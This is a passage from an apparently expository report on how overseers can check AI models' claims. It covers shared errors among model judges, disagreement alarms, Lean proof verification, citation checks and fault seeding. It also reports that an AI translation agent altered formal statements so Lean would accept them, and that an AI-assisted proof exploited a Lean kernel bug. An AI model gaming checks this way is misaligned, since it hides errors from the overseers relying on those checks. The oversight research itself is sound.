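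Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. Some of the panel's shared errors may therefore be different readings of an ambiguous sentence. The result was similar when the judges instead chose the better of two replies, with the panel worth 2.0 votes.

### The consistency floor

An overseer usually doesn't know which claims are false, and so can't calculate a false-agreement rate. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of the rate without that knowledge by extending Fluri and colleagues' consistency checks from one model to two.

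They match each claim with a *complement*, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim, whichever of the two it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and the false-agreement rate cannot be lower than this floor.

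A model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. It is a consistent mistake, so a contradiction check won't find it. If *A* stands for accepting both claims and *F* for a flip, false agreement has four parts:

$$FA = P(A_1, A_2) + P(A_1, F_2) + P(F_1, A_2) + P(F_1, F_2)$$

Without the answers, an overseer can measure only the false agreement in which both models accept both claims in a pair. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. The false-agreement rate is 10%. In six of those ten pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and the overseer sees only that the models accept a claim in common, as they would if both were right.

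The overseer cannot find those four errors by analyzing the answers further without an assumption about which claims are true. Suppose the true and false claims in a pair changed places while both models' answers stayed the same. Agreement on the truth would become a shared flip, but the overseer would see the same answers. A floor of zero is therefore no evidence that two models share no errors.

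Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on claims about simple facts, common misconceptions, short passages and film reviews. Models often lean towards answering yes, which inflates the floor, so the researchers raised the threshold for counting an answer as a yes. With the higher threshold, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on the three sets about passages and reviews. The floor, which is the share that could be proved false, was only 2% to 11%. On simple facts, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false.

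Training for consistency can lower the floor without removing the errors. On one set of reading questions, the researchers trained truth probes on only one claim from each pair. The floor covered 20% of the probes' false agreements, and shared flips made up another 50%. When they trained the probes on both claims, those shares were 5% and 73%. An overseer who relied on contradictions would have found the more consistent probes harder to check.

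Other methods estimate error rates from how often judges agree, but they usually assume that errors are independent. When two models make the same error, a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as evidence that both are right. Gorbett and colleagues used one of these methods to estimate the highest possible false-agreement rate on film reviews. The actual rate exceeded that estimate for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

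### Do activation probes or mixed model families help?

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, reading their activations could reveal a disagreement that doesn't show in their answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' answers with truth probes' classifications of the same claims. They set the thresholds so that each model's probe accepted as many claims as the model did in its answers, then split false agreement into the two terms of the formula.

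| | Models' answers | Activation probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison also favours the probes, because the researchers trained them, but not the models, on labelled claims.

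Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which raised the rate for mixed pairs. Without those two models, the rate for the second type of probe was 8.4% both across and within families.

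The benefit is so small because, by the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and mixing model families removes only part of that correlation. Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer gains far more from measuring a particular pair's errors on questions with known answers than from picking models by maker. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) similarly groups models by how they behave on practice questions, then chooses representatives from the groups.

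An overseer with time to check some of the agreed claims can start with those on which the less certain probe was closest to changing its verdict. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, 23% of the claims in the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% overall. A classifier trained to find false agreements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only about 0.64 on new ones. Reading both models' activations together worked no better than reading the better model's alone, so combining them revealed no extra trace of the shared errors.

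The researchers also prevented the models from reasoning before they answered, and used fixed claims from existing datasets. They suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written, which is more common in practice.

### What disagreement proves

When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and counting their disagreements can give a minimum number of errors. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on six. Exactly one model is wrong on each of those six, so they have made at least six errors between them, and one of them must have made at least three. If they had agreed on all ten questions, that wouldn't prove they were right, because each could still have any number right from none to ten.

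*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes a test that needs only the number of times each of two models answered "true" and "false". The overseer sets a standard, such as being right on more than half of the true claims and more than half of the false ones. For every possible number of true claims, the test checks whether both models could meet the standard. If there is no number for which both could, at least one model has failed to meet it.

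For example, one model judges eight of ten claims true and another judges two true.

- If four or more of the claims are true, the second model recognises at most two of them, which is no more than half.
- If four or more are false, the first model recognises at most two of them, which again is no more than half.

With ten claims, at least one of these must apply, so the overseer knows, without checking any claims, that a model has failed. This works only when the difference between the models is large. If one model had judged six claims true and the other had judged two true, both could have met the standard, but only if exactly three claims were true.

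*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the method to judges that compare two chatbot replies and pick the first, the second or a tie. In its example, GPT-4 and a benchmark's creators graded the same 25 comparisons. Their totals alone prove that at least one judge was right less than half the time on some type of comparison. According to a key built from experts' votes, both were. One agreed with the experts on 25% of the comparisons where the experts preferred the first reply, and the other on 14% of the ties.

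The alarm never goes off by mistake as long as the questions have right answers, but it can't identify which judge is wrong. An overseer who doubts the answer key can add it as another judge, and an alarm may then mean that the key is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that complete agreement between judges doesn't rule out any possible result, so the alarm doesn't go off when they all make the same mistake.

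The method gives an overseer a reason to use judges that are likely to disagree, including weak ones. A less capable model can expose a stronger model's errors if it makes different ones, although someone still has to find out which model is wrong.

### Answers that are more popular than predicted

A majority vote fails when most voters share a mistake. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, describe a way to recover the right answer in some of these cases. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted.

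When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and people who said no expected to be outnumbered, so both groups predicted many yes votes. Fewer people said yes than predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer was no, which is correct.

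To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these percentages but don't know which case is real. Suppose they begin by thinking the two cases equally likely and then treat their own answer as evidence, using Bayes' rule:

| | Share of voters | Their probability that Philadelphia is the capital | Yes votes they predict |
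|---|---|---|---|
| Yes voters | 60% | 60% | 78% |
| No voters | 40% | 20% | 66% |

For instance, a yes voter predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, of the votes will be yes. The average prediction is about 73% yes and 27% no. The actual vote is 60% yes and 40% no, so "no" gets a larger share than predicted.

People's confidence ratings can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions that have opposite correct answers but produce the same votes and confidence, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

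The method provably always finds the best answer the evidence supports, given enough ideal respondents. The proof assumes that people answer honestly, that they have a reasonable idea of how others would vote in each case, and that the panel includes people with the decisive information. If the evidence available to the whole panel is misleading, the method will select a wrong answer. Real respondents fall short of these ideals, but across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

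Results with language models have been less encouraging. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated from many questions how often one model gives a particular answer when another does, and used those rates in place of predictions from the models. They prove that, under their assumptions, a majority vote gives the right answer a larger average lead than the surprisingly popular rule does. They explain that language models have less of the shared bias that the rule corrects. In their tests, a version of the rule that works in the opposite direction outperformed majority voting.

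An overseer can't learn much about the original method from these results. The main proof assumes that models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, which conflicts with what Kim and colleagues and Kohli found, although Ai and colleagues also extend their results to a more general case. The larger problem is that the predictions are averages over all questions. Unlike the predictions people made about Philadelphia, they can't show that most models will probably get a particular question wrong.

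*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) asked three models to predict one another's marks. The original method compares such predictions with the votes, but it assumes a large panel, so the study instead chose the mark with the highest average predicted share of the votes. It treats the results as exploratory because of this change.

Even a faithful version would need at least one model to give the right answer. On the 51 sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, the right answer received no votes, so it couldn't have been more popular than predicted.

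## Which claims can be checked against the world?

An overseer can check a claim against the world when some result other than a model's opinion would be different if the claim were false. This *external verification* can expose errors that every model shares, such as those that all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on. What an overseer learns when a claim passes depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | What a pass establishes | Main cost | How an error gets through |
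|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Translating the statement and proof | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Behaviour of a program | The program gave the right output on the inputs tried | Working out the right outputs | An untested input |
| Physical quantity | The sample had that value, within the instrument's error | Equipment and time | A faulty instrument or an unusual sample |
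| Claim with a source | The source contains the claim | Finding and reading the source | The source is wrong |
| Forecast | The event happened | Waiting | A poor forecaster gets lucky |

### An answer that is hard to find and quick to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others using polynomial formulas. It held that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full:

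$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

A reader can confirm with a short calculation that the determinant is −2 everywhere, then check whether *F* sends two different points to the same point. *F* sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. Since both points have the same output, no map can reverse *F*, and the conjecture is false.

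Finding the formula was much harder. For a typical map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant would have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. But checking the map doesn't require knowing how Fable found it or how often Fable is wrong. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it independently with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

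### What Lean checks

Most proofs are too long to check by hand in this way, and a gap in a plausible argument can be easy to miss. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős were "meaningfully correct".

Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with a program called Lean, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user writes the statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a core program, the *kernel*, checks that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms. A user can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, which reveals the gap.

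*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs as possible attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it advises writing the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The overseer still relies on Lean's logic, the checking software, and whoever wrote the statement.

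Proof-checking software can fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug being reported, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A second checker did not have this bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in the second checker. People and models who read the proof could also see that it was a cheat, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, which predicts that a false proof will survive such scrutiny within a year.

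Translating a proof into Lean takes a lot of work, but it can find errors that further reviews miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a paper that had been through several independent AI reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol then worked continuously for eight days to translate it into Lean. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps that the reviews had missed, and the model repaired them.

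A Lean proof that passes its check doesn't establish that the original written argument was right. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof with a faulty step, and the AI system Aristotle replaced that step with a working one while translating the proof into Lean. The researchers noticed the fault only afterwards and had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out what Aristotle had changed.

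### Does the formal statement mean what its author intended?

Lean cannot check this. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded set of numbers) attains its maximum:

- The faithful version includes the condition that the set isn't empty.
- Another omits that condition, which makes the statement false, because an empty set has no point at which a function could reach its maximum.
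- The last reverses the order of two phrases. "There is an *x* whose value is at least as high as that of every *y*" becomes "for every *y* there is an *x* whose value is at least as high". This is true of any function, since *x* can be *y* itself.

A model could prove the last version in a line or two, and Lean would accept the proof.

Lean's own conventions cause other mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements led by Google DeepMind, once defined a type of polynomial by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power, with zeros above the highest power that appears. Zero is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. An audit of 100 statements from an earlier version found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Four of these were impossible to prove.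 Three were weaker than the intended claim, so a proof of one of them could be mistaken for a proof of the intended claim.

AI translators used to make many such mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87% of the translations as well formed, but two language-model judges accepted only 58% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected were wrong. The agent had revised its drafts to get Lean to accept them, and some of the revisions changed the meaning.

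Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rejected 54 well-formed translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a second review found real errors in only four of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work.

An overseer can reduce the risk by writing the statement before anyone has an answer. *Formal Conjectures* already contained the Jacobian conjecture when Alpöge announced his counterexample, so nobody could adjust the statement to suit the result. Its contributors also run automated provers on the collection, since an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often means a conjecture was misstated.

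Sometimes even the informal question is unclear. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the AI system Aristotle proved one reading of a problem before anyone was sure which reading Erdős had intended. The next day, the person who had announced the result asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version forum participants had settled on.

### Running code and taking measurements

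Running a program tests claims about what it does, but only for the inputs tried. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. Tests are easy to run once somebody knows the right outputs. If a model writes both the program and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both. A model that believes every fourth year is a leap year, for example, could write a calendar that gives 2100 a 29 February and a test that expects one.

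A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the properties in its statement. *Who Watches the Watchers*, on the blog kirancodes.me, describes tests on a ZIP-file program that AI agents had built and proved correct. Malformed files exposed one fault in a part of the program that the proofs did not cover, and another in the Lean software the program runs on.

Measurements also have errors, which matter most when few of the claims are true. Suppose a model proposes 200 compounds as antibiotics and ten of them work. A laboratory test detects 80% of working compounds and wrongly passes 5% of the others. On average, it will pass eight that work and 9.5 that don't, so more than half of the compounds that pass don't work.

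If the false passes happened by chance, repeating the test on everything that passed would leave about six working compounds and, on average, fewer than one false pass. But if a compound glows on its own in a test that measures light, it will pass every time. An overseer needs a different kind of test to catch this false pass, or to catch an error that a model always repeats.

### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

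For claims about history, law or published research, the available check is usually a document. Automated fact-checkers typically work in three steps:

1. They split a text into separate claims that make sense on their own.
2. They search for passages that bear on each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

The first step would split ChatGPT's answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation into separate claims about the title, year and university. The second would ideally find the dissertation's title page, and the third would mark the claims about the title and year as contradicted by that page.

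Each step can go wrong. A claim such as "it rose by 5%" loses its meaning if the fact-checker separates it from the sentence before it, and a search may miss the right document. If the steps were right 95%, 85% and 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right for about 73% of claims.

The third step resembles the task Zhang and colleagues gave their judges, who compared two texts and decided whether they matched. On 53 well-formed translations by another system, the judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers 48 times (91%). They were right about 44 of the 46 translations they accepted, but only four of the seven they rejected. Goel and colleagues found that a model tends to accept errors like its own, so judging without a reference can be much less reliable.

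Court filings show how a citation can name a real source and still be false. In March 2026 a US appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, lists them in an appendix, including these four:

| Case cited | Does it exist? | Does it contain the quotation? | Does it support the claim? |
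|---|---|---|---|
| *Berg v. Knox County* (Sixth Circuit, 2024) | The court could not find it | – | – |
| *In re Continental Vending* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury* | Yes | No | No, it concerns a different question |
| *United States v. Alvarez* | Yes | No quotation given | No, it holds the opposite |

Ordinary software can look up a case and search it for a quotation, which would catch the first three. *Alvarez* would pass both checks, because only someone who understands the decision can tell that the lawyers reversed its meaning.

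Two lawyers did not answer when the Sixth Circuit asked whether they had used AI, and LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that they had. In a Fifth Circuit case a month earlier, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) found that a lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of a brief whose quotations and claims the cited cases did not support. The brief contained 21 errors, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026).

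Checking citations is slow and expensive, which is partly why false ones go unnoticed. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted in a letter to the court in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) that a motion contained AI hallucinations. The firm's review had missed them, and lawyers at another firm pointed them out. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations.

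### When the reference is wrong

A reference can itself be wrong, outdated or machine-written, so checking a claim against it can confirm a falsehood or reject a truth. Zhang and colleagues collected 227 textbook statements, of which 18 were either false as printed or had lost necessary context when the researchers extracted them.

References also go out of date. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange with Claude about the Jacobian conjecture shortly after Alpöge announced a counterexample. Claude answered that nobody had found one. An overseer who checked the news against a textbook from the previous year would have made the same mistake.

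A false claim can end up in the records that people use to check it. When the judges in *Whiting* searched the legal database Westlaw for the missing *Berg* decision, the only document they found that cited it was the lawyers' own brief. A fact-checker that only counted mentions would have treated the brief as support. The judges also looked up the citation number and searched their court's archive, and found no such decision.

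Tracing a claim to its origin can also correct an honest mistake. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal posed a problem about infinite networks that required a certain number to be "at most" a given size. Erdős omitted the "at most" in a paper the next year. *Formal Conjectures* recounts that the difference became clear only after Google's AlphaProof and visitors to a website found trivial solutions to versions of the later wording.

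Checking a claim in several ways helps if the checks are likely to fail for different reasons. Two checks that rely on the same document may miss the same falsehood, as may two models trained on the same text. An overseer therefore has to know where each source's information came from before counting it as separate evidence. This tracing has to stop somewhere, and the last reference could also be wrong. That reference can still reveal a model's errors if its own errors have different causes, just as a dipstick can reveal a broken fuel gauge.

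### Waiting for the outcome

An overseer can score a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, the squared penalty already described for training models to state their confidence, is proper. The plain difference between forecast and outcome isn't. The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely:

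| Stated probability | Plain difference | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the plain difference, the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain. Under the Brier score, exaggeration makes the expected penalty worse.

Suppose a system gives four events probabilities of 90%, 80%, 30% and 95%, and only the first two happen. Its squared-error penalties are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.90, for an average of 0.26. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would average 0.25, so one confident error made the system score worse than that forecaster despite three good forecasts.

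A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster's accuracy, because an event with a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten. Suppose that events a system rates at 90% actually happen 80% of the time. It would take about 36 such forecasts for the expected gap between the stated and observed rates to reach two standard errors, which is roughly where chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

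The outcome of a one-off or distant event comes too late to help an overseer decide whether to trust a forecast of it. If a model predicts that a dam will survive a once-in-a-century flood, somebody has to approve the design long before the flood comes. Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If the model predicts that the dam will fail and engineers strengthen it, nobody will learn whether the original design would have held. A good record on short-term forecasts helps only if the same skill carries over to long-term ones.

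### Claims with no available check

No amount of work can settle some claims, such as whether a general would have won a lost battle with more troops. An overseer can still look for parts or consequences of the claim that can be checked. If the model's argument depends on reinforcements having been a day's march away, a map and the army's records may show that they were much further, which would undermine the argument. Confirming the distance, however, would not prove that the general would have won.

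An overseer who accepts every claim that passes these partial checks will accept many false ones. Recording such a claim as unresolved is safer, and does no harm unless somebody has to act on it. If a decision can't wait, the overseer needs another way to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong.

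## What do questions with known answers show about the rest?

An overseer can estimate how often a model is wrong on unchecked questions from its error rate on questions whose answers the overseer already has. Suppose a model lists the notice period in each of 10,000 contracts. A lawyer reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and compares the model's answers with their own. Each of the 300 is a *known-answer item*. If the model got 12 wrong, the best estimate is that it also got about 4% of the others wrong, though because of chance the true rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 7%. The lawyer still doesn't know which of the other contracts the model misread.

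People sometimes use "ground-truth probe" for both known-answer items and activation probes. An activation probe scores a single claim from the model's internals, while a known-answer item tests the model by its answers and contributes to an error rate for a group of them. A known-answer item can reveal a false belief that an activation probe would probably score as true.

The lawyer in this example checked real work after the model had done it, but an overseer can also prepare items in advance and plant them among the real ones. Forensic laboratories and airports test people this way. In a blind proficiency test, a laboratory receives a prepared sample disguised as ordinary casework. Airport X-ray software can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener reports it. Because a random sample of bags would contain almost no real weapons, planting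 them is the only practical way to measure how many a screener would miss.

### How many correct answers are enough?

If the lawyer finds no errors in the 300 contracts, the model's error rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

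So 300 items without an error support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. One error in 300 items raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

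The rule assumes independent trials, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes. If all 300 contracts came from the same template, the lawyer would have tested the model on one clause 300 times, which is much weaker evidence than testing it on 300 different clauses. The bound also applies only to the error rate across the overall mix of items. If 15 of the 300 contracts were in German and the model read them all correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for German contracts would be about 18%.

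Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many checked answers, so the method is poorly suited to rare but disastrous errors. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below one in a million would take three million checked answers. The bound also doesn't cover questions that people can't answer, however many other answers they check. If the lawyer can determine the notice period only where a contract states it plainly, the model's record on those contracts gives no bound on its error rate for ambiguous ones.

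### Planting errors to test a reviewer

Overseers often rely on a reviewer, human or machine, to find errors in a system's work. To measure how many the reviewer misses, they can plant some errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Software engineers call this *fault seeding*. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, and also find 40 real ones. They caught 80% of the planted errors. If they caught 80% of the real ones too, there were 50 real errors to begin with, and 10 are still hidden. With *S* planted errors, of which reviewers find *s*, and *r* real errors found, the estimated number of real errors is

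$$\hat{N} = r \cdot \frac{S}{s}$$

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of planting known errors in a program to estimate how many others it contains. The report compares this to counting wildlife, where biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. It also describes a version without planted errors, in which two people search the same program separately and the errors the first person finds serve as the marked ones. If one finds 20, the other finds 25 and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 6, or about 83. An overseer could do this with two AI reviewers, but models tend to make the same mistakes. If both overlook the same errors, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

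The estimate is also imprecise when there are few planted errors. Finding 16 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the number of real errors could be between about 42 and 71. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted errors and 219 real ones. The estimate is then 300 real errors, with 81 still hidden, and a proportionally narrower range of about 270 to 350.

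Someone also has to confirm that the flagged errors are real. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker for research papers found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. The seeding formula then gives an estimate of about 438 mistakes in those papers, 175 of which the checker missed. Counting all 316 flags as mistakes would have raised the estimate to 527.

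If a test contains only planted errors, a reviewer that rejects nearly everything can look excellent. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 language models 114 pairs of hardware designs written in code, each pair with one correct version and one faulty version. The models judged one version at a time. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Reviewer | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
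|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 would rank above Claude Haiku 5.5 if they were judged only on faulty designs, but GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct ones. An overseer should therefore include items known to be right. The overseer should also check the reviewer's reasons, because Llama flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual fault in only 41%.

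### Are planted errors as hard to find as real ones?

The estimate of 50 real errors depends on reviewers finding planted and real errors equally easily. Suppose there were another 60 real errors of a kind that reviewers never notice. The reviewers would still find 16 planted errors and 40 real ones, so the formula would still give 50, but the true number would be 110.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test of this assumption. Researchers took 17 programs written independently for the same task and planted one error in each of 408 versions. Both planted and real errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which suggests that the two groups are roughly comparable. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one.

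The way people create deliberate errors also affects how easy they are to catch. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared how often test suites caught different kinds of fault in eight programs. Faults generated automatically, by swapping an operator or deleting a statement, were about as easy to catch as real ones. Faults that engineers had planted by hand, trying to be realistic, were harder to catch. Only one of the eight programs came with real faults, so the comparison may not hold generally.

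Generated faults seem to be too easy for language models that review code by reading it. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds of fault, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) but only nine of 504 generated ones (1.8%). An overseer who had tested these reviewers with generated faults would have expected about a third as many misses as occurred with real ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar gap for false citations. GPT-5.1 detected 85% of those that researchers had made by altering entries but 66% of those that language models had produced, although the second set was small.

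Mahmud suggests that a generated fault often changes one visible symbol, while a fault written by a language model sits in code that the model produced to look right. This may also explain why Andrews and colleagues got a different result, since a test suite runs the program and is unaffected by how plausible the code looks.

The catch rate also depends on how well the planted errors are hidden. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI reviewers caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important sentences. On the final set, the best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. These figures help compare the systems, but they don't show what share of the errors in ordinary papers the systems would catch.

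Litvak suggests estimating each type of error separately. If the systems catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, the overseer would assume there are ten times as many real ones as the systems found. This doesn't work for a type that no system catches, because both the catch rate and the number found are zero.

Even questions with a good spread of difficulty may not match the types of error that occur in practice. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that when language models wrote code for real projects, nearly half the errors came from using an attribute that an object didn't have, while on an artificial test set, most errors were failed checks of a program's logic. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests developed mainly from model-written code often missed the more varied errors made by people. An overseer who wants to know how well reviewers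 catch an AI system's errors should therefore plant errors that the system has made before, though these will leave out any kind of error that nobody has caught.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

Expert answers are expensive, while another language model can judge every item cheaply but may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. The cheap judge assesses a large number of items, experts check a small random sample, and the difference between judge and experts on that sample corrects the judge's overall figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate of an average as

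$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

For an error rate, *f* is 1 if the judge marks an answer wrong and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is the expert's verdict on the same scale. The first term is the share of the *N* unlabelled answers that the judge marks wrong. The second term is the judge's average bias on the *n* answers that experts have also checked.

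Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers as wrong. Experts check another 200 answers and find 36 errors (18%). The judge flags 26 of those 200 (13%), 24 of them correctly. Because the judge's figure is five percentage points too low on the sample, the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 17%.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 12% | 11.4% to 12.6% |
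| Experts alone, 200 answers | 18% | 12.7% to 23.3% |
| Judge corrected by experts | 17% | 13.3% to 20.7% |

The judge's own interval is narrow but misleading, because it ignores the judge's bias. The corrected interval accounts for that bias and is still narrower than the interval from the experts' checks alone. The experts would have had to check about 420 answers to get an interval that narrow without the judge.

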